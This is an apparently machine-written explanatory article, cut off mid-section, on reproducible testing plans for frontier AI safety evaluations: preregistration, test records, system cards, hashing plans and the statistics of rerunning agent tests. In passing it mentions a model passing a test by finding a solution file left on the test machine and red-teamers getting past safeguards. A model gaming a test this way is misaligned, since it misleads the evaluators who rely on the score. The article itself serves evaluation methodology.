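# Reproducible testing plans for frontier AI developers and the checking of safety claims

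## What is a reproducible testing plan, and what is it meant to verify?

A reproducible testing plan is a document in which an AI developer sets out, before testing begins, what it will test, how it will test it, and which result will lead to which decision. It is detailed enough that someone outside the company could run the same test later. Proposals for such plans concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used in training. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyber-attacks, and then publish the conclusion that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders mostly have to take that conclusion on trust. With a plan written in advance and good records of the testing, they could check at least part of it.

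Nobody has settled what such a plan should look like. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote that consistent practices for making AI tests valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge", in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its notice presenting draft guidance. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues also found no generally established protocol outside the frontier developers' own practices, and proposed one.

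### From a test score to a safety claim

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, using a defined set of tasks and a way of scoring the answers. Whether a score is alarming depends on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for, where its thresholds lie and what it will do when a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that had such a policy by the end of 2025. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. The developer compares the model's test results with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back. It then summarises the testing and the safeguards in a system card, the report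 it publishes with the model.

OpenAI went through these stages in public with its model Astra in 2026. Under the company's framework, a model meets the Critical threshold for cyber-security if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. In August, after preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. In further testing, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the tasks or their answers might have been in the training data, a problem called contamination, the testers built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In expert-led assessments, Astra also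 broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold, judged that new safeguards reduced the risk enough, and released it on September 3 with a system card.

OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold in words and did not set a score for reaching it. Most frameworks do the same, though METR singled out those of xAI and Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. People therefore have to judge what the scores show about whether a model has reached the threshold, and then whether the safeguards are sufficient.

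A testing plan's end product is a safety claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a published assertion that a highly capable model is below a threshold of concern, adequately safeguarded or suitable for release. The paper distinguishes this from a descriptive score, such as "The model answers 70% of these questions", which becomes part of a safety claim once the developer uses it to argue for a release or to argue that the model has not crossed a threshold. Some safety claims are only loosely connected to any single score. For example, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent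 incidents.

Suppose a developer announces that its new model solved 36 of 200 cyber-security tasks, or 18%, and that the model may be released because this is below the company's threshold of 25%.

An outsider cannot tell from this statement which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the developer tested, or whether customers will get the same one. It is also unclear how much elicitation the testers did, meaning how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, extra attempts, further training, or a good scaffold (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps). The grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, could have marked correct solutions wrong. If the safeguards were on and the model refused 60 of the tasks, it solved 36 of the 140 it attempted, which is about 26% and over the threshold. The developer might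 have run the test five times and published the lowest score, or chosen the 25% threshold after seeing the result. Nothing in the announcement connects a score of 25% on these tasks with any particular real-world danger.

### Plan, record and report

Three documents could fill these gaps, and discussions of AI testing often run them together.

The testing plan comes first, and its value depends on its being dated before the results. Researchers in medicine and psychology call writing such a plan preregistration. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines preregistration as agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that test AI. Under the protocol of Carro and colleagues, evaluators deposit their plan in a time-stamped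 repository, publicly or in confidence, before the main data collection. They may depart from the plan, but must explain every departure in a final report. In the 200-task case, a dated plan would show that the developer had chosen the tasks and the 25% before it saw a score. A safety framework cannot show this, because it is a standing policy for all of a company's models and seldom specifies a particular set of tasks.

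The test record is what the developer keeps from the testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, the logs of any AI grader, and the versions and settings used, because without these details it may be impossible to interpret the logs or rerun the test later. The invented developer would keep the 200 transcripts with their marks, the settings, and a note of any departures from the plan. If a company has an excellent record but no plan, an outsider could rerun the test but could not find out whether the company set the threshold before it saw the score. A plan without a record would tell the outsider only what the company had intended to do.

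The published report, usually a system card, is a summary for readers who see neither the plan nor the record. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reports that cover chemical and biological dangers. Among other things, they ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They find that current reports frequently omit basic details of method. Even the name of a public benchmark may not identify the test. For its o3 model, OpenAI used a version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory protocols, that it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended answers. OpenAI disclosed that it did this to make the test harder and more realistic, but a reader who ran the original questions would have run a different test. McCaslin and colleagues also concede that outsiders may be unable to rerun everything even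 from a very detailed report, because the model version, the scaffold or the tasks may be private.

The difference between record and report matters most when a published number is wrong. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, nineteen days after releasing the model because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The mistake had little consequence because HealthBench played no part in the cyber-security decision. But someone with the record could have found the wrong setting, which cannot be detected from a percentage alone.

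### Repeating, reproducing and replicating a test

Once the materials exist, people can rerun a test in several ways, but the terms for these are notoriously confused. The most useful definitions come from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to computing papers whose results other researchers have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), an independent group reproduces a result when it obtains the same result using the authors' own artifacts, meaning their code, data and other digital materials. It replicates the result when it obtains the same result using artifacts it has developed completely independently. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* uses the term "repeatability" for researchers rerunning their own work. These terms apply to the 200 cyber-security tasks as follows.

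| Term | Who runs the test | Whose materials | In the 200-task case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The developer | Its own | The developer runs the 200 tasks a second time |
| Reproduce | Another party | The developer's | An outside team runs the same 200 tasks with the developer's scaffold, settings and grader |
| Replicate independently | Another party | Newly built | An outside team writes its own cyber-security tasks and scaffold |

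The model stays the same in every row because it is what is being tested. Outsiders therefore depend on the developer for access to the right checkpoint, whereas in much of computing research they can often rebuild the whole experiment themselves.

A New York bill of 2025 used "replicate" for what ACM calls reproducing. The text published by the New York State Senate would have required developers to keep test information in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", a duty that lawmakers later removed. Third parties who work from the developer's own information are reproducing the test in ACM's sense. The confusion is understandable, because ACM itself used the two terms the other way round until 2020, when it swapped them to match the rest of science. ACM's definitions also require the same result, whereas the bill's wording covered only the procedure. Even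 if a developer had fully met the duty, an outside team could have followed the procedure and got a different score.

A second team can get "the same result" without getting an identical number. The first version of ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* requires agreement within a tolerance acceptable for that type of experiment, and adds that any differences should not change the main claims. If the second team found that the model solved 33 or 40 tasks instead of 36, the developer's statement would stand. If the model solved 52, or 26%, it would be over the threshold and the argument for release would fail.

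Reproduction is the easier check to arrange but the weaker one. ACM acknowledges this in the same document, where it treats rerunning author-supplied materials as a first step. Rerunning the materials also repeats their faults. If the grader marks correct solutions as failures, it will do so again for the second team, and both teams will report 18%. A team that builds its own tasks and grader would not inherit that fault, but if it gets 30%, it cannot tell at once whether the developer made an error or its own tasks were easier. A failed reproduction is more informative on this point because the two runs were supposed to be alike, so the cause must be chance, an unrecorded setting, a changed model or a mistake.

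### Three questions about a published result

Someone who can see the plan, the record and the report can check whether the developer did what it said by comparing them, without running the model. If the plan lists 240 tasks and the report gives a score out of 200, the record should show why the other 40 were left out. There may be a good reason, such as broken software in those tasks, but Carro and colleagues are concerned with the bad reasons. Commercial developers have a strong incentive to make their models look good, and they can do so by reporting only the favourable tests or choosing the most flattering metric. The system cards they examined contained very little about whether the developer had run other tests and left them out. Carro and colleagues compare this to medicine, where drug companies often hid evidence of side effects, and where most jurisdictions now require companies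 to register their methods and analysis plans before a clinical trial.

To find out whether a test result would recur, someone else has to run the test again. Comparing documents isn't enough, because an accurate record may describe a fluke. In the RAND working paper *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) define reproducibility for AI evaluations as the ability to get consistent results from the same input data, methods, code and conditions. They accept that it may not apply to every kind of evaluation, but want developers to justify its absence. In the Astra case, another team with the right access could run the 20 V8 tasks again, but reproducibility may not apply to the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, because they depended on what particular people decided to try.

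Whether the result supports the safety claim depends on validity, the degree to which a test measures what the claim is about. Paskov and colleagues rightly list validity separately from reproducibility, and they describe evaluation results as a proxy for how a model could or would behave once people are using it. A developer may follow its plan exactly, and an outside team may confirm the 18%, even though the prompts were so poor that a determined attacker would double that figure with the same model. A testing plan helps with validity only indirectly. The developer has to write down why these 200 tasks represent the danger and why the threshold is 25%, so critics can dispute specific reasons.

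## What must a plan and its records contain for someone else to repeat the test?

An outside team repeating the 200-task test would have to guess any detail the developer had not written down, and each guess could change the score. Most of these details belong in both the plan and the record, because testers may depart from the plan.

### The model and how the testers ran it

The plan must identify the checkpoint more exactly than by product name. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, give the example of one model that may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4" in different places. Without an exact identifier, a team repeating the test may use a later and more capable version, get a higher score and wrongly accuse the developer of understating the danger. If a developer tested only an earlier version than the one it released, McCaslin and colleagues want it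 to estimate how much the two differ in ability. The same checkpoint can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, since some store its weights at lower precision or accept shorter inputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore advises evaluators to also record the provider.

If the record does not show whether the safeguards were on, readers cannot tell whether a model failed a task because it could not solve it or because it refused to try. Removing safeguards does not always raise a model's score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because training the model not to refuse had damaged its abilities. They recommend testing both versions.

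The system prompt is the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's request. If the developer's prompt told the model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, a second team that left this out might get many more refusals. Sampling settings control how the model chooses each next word. At a high temperature, for instance, it picks unlikely words more often. Many models also have a setting for how long they reason before answering. A team that does not know these settings cannot tell whether a different score comes from chance or from a different configuration. A team that does know them still will not get identical transcripts, because answers vary even at temperature zero, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes.

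The plan should give the scaffold's version number and list the tools that came with it. Recording internet access is especially important because a model that can search the web may find the answers there. In their RAND working paper, Paskov and colleagues also recommend that developers document the hardware, the operating system and the software libraries. These details matter in a cyber-security test because an attack that works on one version of a library may fail on the next.

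The plan and its records must state how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and how much time the model gets for each attempt, and how many attempts it gets at each task. If the developer stops each attempt after an hour and does not report that limit, a second team that allows four hours may find the model much more dangerous. The number of attempts also affects the score. If every task were equally hard, a model that solved 18% of them in one attempt would solve 63% with five attempts at each. The actual gain would be smaller because real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model cannot solve some of them however often it tries. Still, a score means little to a reader who does not know how many attempts the model had.

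### The tasks, the marking and the decision

A benchmark's name may cover several sets of questions, even when nobody has altered the benchmark as OpenAI altered ProtocolQA. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to accuracy on the advanced questions of MATH-500, which is only one benchmark in the MATH family. Task sets also change as their makers fix broken items. If the plan omits the version or how the testers chose a subset, the second team may unknowingly run an easier or harder test.

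The record should describe the grader and its error rate. If the grader missed 30% of correct solutions in the 200-task test, the reported 36 successes would really be about 51, which is above the 25% threshold. People measure the error rate by re-marking a sample of the answers. When the grader is an AI model, McCaslin and colleagues ask which model it was, how the developer had modified it and how closely it agreed with human experts, partly because AI graders can favour models from their own family. Graders may also wrongly pass a model that found a solution file left on the test machine, and only someone who reads the transcripts is likely to notice.

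Without a human baseline, readers cannot tell whether 18% is the level of a student or of a professional attacker. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, because the word "expert" alone does not show how skilled they are. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate checklist for human baselines.

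The developer should record the score that would change its decision and why it chose that score. Without this threshold, a second team could rerun the test but could not tell whether its result confirmed the safety claim. The plan also needs a stopping rule that sets how many tasks and runs count and when testers may repeat a task or run. Otherwise, testers could keep going until they get a score they like.

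Finally, the testers need a log of departures from the plan, because things go wrong in any large test. If 12 of the 200 tasks crashed and the developer dropped them without recording it, a team that ran all 200 would get a different score and have no way to find out why.

### Why the plan has to come first

Researchers in medicine, psychology, physics and economics have used preregistration to guard against the same temptations. As Carro and colleagues describe it, the plan sets out the hypotheses, methods and analysis, and researchers may keep it hidden in a repository such as the Open Science Framework until they choose to publish. In some cases other scientists review it first and suggest changes. Researchers link to the plan when they submit their paper, so reviewers can see which analyses were planned and which were added later. This discourages selective reporting and "p-hacking" (trying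 different analyses until something looks statistically significant) and, according to Carro and colleagues, tends to reduce false positives.

When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the flattering result is a low score, and the developer can get one by testing badly, with a weak prompt or a tight budget. It can also choose among results. Suppose a model has a 28% chance of solving each of the 200 tasks, which puts it above the 25% threshold. A single run would still score below 25% about 15% of the time. If the developer ran the test five times and published the lowest score, the chance of that score being below the threshold would be about 56%. If it checked the score after only 50 tasks, it would have about a one in three chance of seeing a figure under 25%, and could stop there. It could also decide afterwards whether to count refusals, or whether one success in three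 attempts is enough. A dated plan removes these choices, or at least makes them visible.

A plan written before anyone has tried the model may need to change, because prompts need tuning and a new model may behave in unexpected ways. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science deals with much of this by keeping the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Under that split, a developer with 200 good tasks would have only 40 to 60 for the final score, and would do better to write some extra tasks for tuning. Carro and colleagues also let evaluators revise a registered plan after a pilot, provided that they keep the original and explain the changes.

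Preregistration can save time too. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes a version in which evaluators approve the experiments, and even draft the report of results, before setting up the model. Carro and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute has said it uses preregistration to speed up its work. Saving time may be the more persuasive argument for companies that test models in the last weeks before a release.

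### Proving the date of a secret plan

A developer may want to keep its plan secret, for example to keep the tasks out of training data. It can still use a cryptographic hash function to prove later that it has not altered the plan. Such a function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "25%" to "30%" in the plan would give a completely different one. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly work out the file from its hash or construct a second file with the same hash.

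Before running the test, the developer adds a long random number to the finished plan, computes a hash of the two together, and deposits the hash with an outside party that records the date. After the test, the developer gives the plan and the random number to an auditor, who computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the auditor has the plan that existed on the recorded date. Without the random number, an outsider who knew everything in the plan except the threshold could hash a hundred versions, from 1% to 100%, and see which one matched the deposited hash.

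A developer that deposits only a hash of its plan could still have run the test in secret beforehand. It could also deposit hashes of two plans, one with a threshold of 15% and one with 25%, and later reveal only the convenient one. A register could prevent this selective disclosure by linking each hash to a named model and requiring the developer to reveal the plan behind every hash. Secret testing beforehand is harder to prevent. Carro and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers comment on the plan before testing, because even small required changes make it risky to register a study that has already been run. Reviewers can't do this from a hash alone, so depositing the plan confidentially with a regulator or trusted reviewer seems better where the developer can accept it.

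### A specification for the 200-task test

The plan for the invented cyber-security test could fit on one page, with the long materials in appendices.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves fewer than 25% of tasks that resemble attacks on a small company's network |
| Checkpoint | Release candidate 3 and its variant trained not to refuse, each identified by the hash of its weights file; run both on the developer's own servers. If the released version differs, repeat the test |
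| Safeguards | Use the non-refusing variant with content filters off for the score that counts. Run the release candidate with all safeguards on and report that score separately |
| System prompt | Full text in Appendix A |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0; highest reasoning effort |
| Scaffold and tools | Scaffold version 2.3.0; command line, Python and a debugger; no internet access. Copies of the test machines in Appendix B |
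| Budget | 2 million tokens or four hours per attempt, whichever runs out first |
| Attempts | Three per task; one success is enough |
| Tasks | All 200 tasks of set version 1.0.0. Tune prompts only on 60 further tasks, which do not count |
| Grader | A program checks whether the model retrieved a secret string from the target machine. Two engineers read every success and 40 random failures, and report the error rate. If they find more than one wrong mark among the failures, they repair the program and re-mark everything |
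| Human baseline | 12 junior security testers, ten tasks each, so that three people try each of 40 random tasks for up to four hours. In 10 of the 40 tasks (25%), at least one of the three succeeded |
| Threshold | 50 or more solved tasks: no release without new safeguards. Reason: below the baseline, the model adds little to what three junior testers can do |
| Stopping rule | Complete all 200 tasks before computing the score. Repeat an attempt only if equipment fails |
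| Departures | Log each with its date, its reason and the person who approved it |
| Date | Deposit the hash of this plan before the first attempt that counts |

The record would then show, entry by entry, what the testers actually did, including the engineers' corrections to the marks.

The baseline rests on only 40 tasks, so the junior testers' real success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, which makes the 25% threshold uncertain too. The decision rule also ignores chance variation in the model's score. A more cautious developer could require the score's whole 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the result, to lie below 25%. Under Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the interval, this would allow at most 37 solved tasks. The reported 36 would just pass, but a second team that found 40 would have to call for more testing.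 The developer has to choose between these rules before it knows the score.

### What the published standards ask for

Researchers and government bodies have published several standards that overlap with this page. Most of them concern the final report.

STREAM is the most detailed. McCaslin and colleagues at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI and Stanford wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines, and interpretation. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For full credit on elicitation, for example, it must include the sampling settings and the token or time limits as well as a list of methods. The developer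 must also say whether it set its thresholds before or after the test, how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

A report that met every STREAM criterion would fill in most of the page above, but an outside team would still lack some of what it needs to repeat the test. STREAM gives full credit for example prompts, though a rerun needs all of them, and it has no criterion for a stopping rule. McCaslin and colleagues also accept that a report on a badly flawed test can comply, as long as readers can see the flaws. They think extending the standard to cyber-security would be relatively straightforward.

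*EvalCards* (2025) asks for much less. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, most of them at the University of Copenhagen, reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card that developers can fill in easily. The card lists the kinds of input and output tested, the languages, and each benchmark with its metric, score and prompting method. It also has space for risk assessments by outsiders, and the developer should publish a procedure for challenging the developer's claims. The sample cards have no fields for sampling settings, token budgets or scaffolds, so a reader could use one to compare models but not to rerun an agent test, in which the model works through a task with tools.

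*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 25 papers and interviews with ten experts, recommends that testers report who they were and what expertise they had, who chose and paid them, what access and resources they received, and whether anyone independent reviewed the work. It also recommends that they state what would make the result out of date, such as further training of the model. This information would help a reader judge how hard the testers had tried and whether they had a reason to go easy on the developer, but it would not help a second team configure the software. For the technical details of a benchmark, the paper refers readers to other checklists.

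Evaluation Cards are a separate project, although Ruchira Dhar, the first author of *EvalCards*, and Anka Reuel, a co-author of *Audit Cards*, worked on it. Their tool automatically collects published results and flags missing settings, such as temperature, maximum output length or prompt template. Because it works from published documents, Reuel and colleagues deliberately leave commitments made before a test to preregistration systems.

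Two sets of recommendations cover the plan as well as the report. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers the design, implementation, execution and documentation of an evaluation, and was written partly for developers with testing duties under the EU's AI Act. RAND recommends preregistering the analysis, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budgets, and giving baseline scores for comparison. Carro and colleagues criticize these suggestions, along with STREAM, for giving few details on how to preregister. Their own protocol, PREP-Eval, sets out the procedure in six phases. The third ends with depositing the plan, and the sixth with the final report.

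Official guidance arrived in 2026. It is voluntary and so far concentrates on tests that software can run and mark. NIST's draft AI 800-2, opened for comment in January, covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced a companion publication on the statistical analysis. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that in August NIST released a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own evaluations.

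The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based their July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators on the NIST draft. The guidance is the most useful official document for the test record because it covers settings, versions, logs and the validation of graders. However, it largely leaves agent tests, such as the 200 tasks, to other documents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents next. For now, evaluators can use the example protocol for testing autonomous abilities that METR (2024) designed for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars.

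| Standard | Authors | Tests covered | Plan or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Report |
| EvalCards | Dhar and colleagues | Benchmarks for general-purpose models | Report |
| Audit Cards | Staufer and colleagues | Audits of any type | Report |
| Evaluation Cards | Reuel and colleagues | Published benchmark results | Report |
| Preliminary suggestions | RAND | Benchmarks and studies with human participants | Both |
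| PREP-Eval | Carro and colleagues | Any AI evaluation | Both |
| AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Automated benchmarks | Both |
| Network guidance | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated tests, mainly without agents | Plan and record |

To make its test repeatable, a developer could combine PREP-Eval's procedure with STREAM's level of detail. It would still have to supply the complete prompts, code and test machines separately, because they can't fit in a report.

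### When people are part of the test

A computer can rerun the 200 tasks from stored files, but some of the most important safety tests depend on people. In a human uplift study, researchers measure how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task, such as planning a laboratory procedure. They typically assign some participants at random to use the model and others to use ordinary tools such as internet search. A second team cannot rerun this study like software, because the original participants have already practised the task, new participants have different skills, and the comparison group's search engine may have improved since.

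A second team can repeat the protocol, so the plan has to say how the researchers will recruit participants and assign them to groups, what training, time and tools each group will get, and who will mark the work without knowing which group it came from. It should also fix the number of participants, because researchers could otherwise keep adding people until the difference looks reassuring. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) and found that researchers had begun to develop shared libraries of tasks and test infrastructure with version numbers. These would hold everything constant except the people, so a second study might still get a different result simply because it recruited different people.

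Red-teaming, in which experts attack a model or try to misuse it, is harder to standardise because its value lies in ideas that nobody planned. The developer can still decide in advance the number of experts, their hours, their access to the model and the scale for rating what they find. Paskov and colleagues would also have the developer report how it found and vetted the experts. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, includes a worked example of a plan for red-teaming GPT-3 to find prompts that often produce false statements.

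Red-teaming results are easier for others to check when the experts find a way past the safeguards than when they don't. The record of a successful attack contains the prompt, which a second team can try on the same checkpoint within minutes. If the experts find nothing, the record shows only that these people failed in the time they had. Developers rely on this second result when they claim that their safeguards are adequate, but a new team following the same protocol may well succeed.

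## How closely can a test of an AI model be repeated?

A second team with the developer's exact model and materials will almost never get identical transcripts, but on a test with a few hundred tasks its score will usually fall within a few percentage points of the original. If the team uses a different scaffold, token budget or number of attempts, the score can move by ten points or more. In the 200-task test, where the developer reported 18% against a threshold of 25%, a ten-point increase would reverse the decision.

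### Why the same settings give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token, its answers vary, because computers round numbers and the result of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order in which the chip adds the terms. Providers process many users' requests together in batches, and batch size can change that order. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which draws on work by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the same request can land in a different batch each time. The differences are tiny and matter mainly when more than one token is reasonably likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them and found that they were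 negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That is fewer than three of AIME's 30 problems, and on the larger MATH500 set the standard deviation was about 1 point. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost vanished. A developer could use 32-bit numbers on its own servers, though it would need more memory, but an outside team that reaches the model over the internet usually cannot choose the number format.

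Small differences grow when a model works through a task in many steps. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three open models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature zero did not narrow the spread. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

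Lowering the temperature is a poor way to make a safety test more repeatable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, with one scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4% at temperature zero. A developer that chose zero to get more repeatable results would have understated the model's ability by about a third.

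### How far chance can move a score

When each task is marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 36 successes in 200 tasks, a score of 18%, the standard error is the square root of 0.18 × 0.82 / 200, or about 2.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 13% to 23%.

This interval assumes, as Miller puts it, that the tasks were drawn at random from a much larger imagined population of similar tasks. It therefore covers chance both in which tasks the developer wrote and in how the model did on each of them. If a second team reruns the same 200 tasks, only the model's answers can vary, so its score should vary less. How much less depends on how the model's chance of success differs from task to task. A rerun would vary as much as a run on fresh tasks if the model had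 an 18% chance on every task, and not at all if it always solved the same 36 and always failed the rest.

Real agents fall in between. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks, in which 78% of the variance in scores came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between runs of the same task. With those proportions, the 200-task score would have a standard error of about 1.3 points, or two and a half tasks, on a rerun. 95% of the time, two runs on the same tasks would differ by no more than about 7 solved tasks, compared with about 15 if the second team wrote new tasks of the same kind.

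NIST calls the score on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and the expected score on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The narrow margin is the right one for judging a rerun. But the invented developer's claim covers tasks that resemble attacks on a small company's network, not just these 200, so the wide margin is the right one for judging it.

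Even the wide margin is too narrow if the tasks come in groups. Suppose the 200 tasks use 40 simulated networks, with five tasks on each, and a model that cannot get into a network fails all five. In the extreme case, where all five results on a network always match, the test has only 40 independent observations. The standard error rises to about 6 points and the interval runs from 6% to 30%, well past the threshold. Miller found that allowing for such clusters tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Clustering makes less difference to a rerun, because the networks stay the same.

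A second team can also learn more from the same data by comparing the runs task by task. Suppose it solves 48 tasks, 12 more than the developer did. The totals differ by 6 points with a standard error of about 4, so chance could easily explain the difference. But suppose both teams solved 34 of the same tasks, the developer alone solved 2 and the second team alone solved 14. If only chance separated the runs, the 16 disagreements should split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur less than once in 200 reruns. Miller's formula for paired results gives a standard error of 2 points instead of 4. Something in the set-up has probably changed, and the second team can look for the cause in the 14 tasks that only it solved. This comparison requires the developer to have kept the result for each task, not just the total.

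Averaging several runs helps too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models answer each problem once and a researcher compares their total scores, the difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. The number of runs needed rises steeply as the difference shrinks. At the typical run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues saw, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36.

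### Several attempts at each task

The number of attempts alone could put the developer's model above the 25% threshold. If its 36 successes came from one attempt at each task and the second team allows three, the expected score is between 18%, if the model solves the same 36 tasks every time, and about 45% (1 − 0.82³), if every task is equally hard.

In the 87-task experiment from *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sonnet succeeded on 19.3% of single attempts. It solved 24 tasks (28%) at least once in five attempts and 12 (14%) all five times. With a 25% threshold, the model would pass or fail depending on which figure the developer published. Bjarnason and colleagues found a wider spread for DeepSWE-preview with its own training scaffold: 34.4% in one attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five and 15.5% in all five. If all the tasks had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved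 88% of them at least once in five attempts.

The relevant measure of a dangerous ability is usually whether a model succeeds in any of several attempts, because an attacker can try again, but safeguards have to work every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) studied how far accuracy on a single try overstates consistency. The researchers collected 544 questions that people find easy, in 136 families of four closely related variants, and sampled six answers to each question from 18 recent models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, 16 answers in a row, averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked lower, fell from 91.2% to 63.0%.

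If Claude Opus 5.5's errors had been random and spread evenly over the questions, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 23% of the time. Many of its errors must therefore come from particular questions. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Wording also mattered. In one family of questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though the other three variants caused few problems. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one earlier model got wrong, so their figures don't measure how often models make errors in ordinary use. The arithmetic of repeated tries still applies to safeguards. If a filter stops 98% of harmful requests and its failures are independent, an attacker who tries 16 times has a 28% chance of getting through at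 least once.

### What a different set-up does

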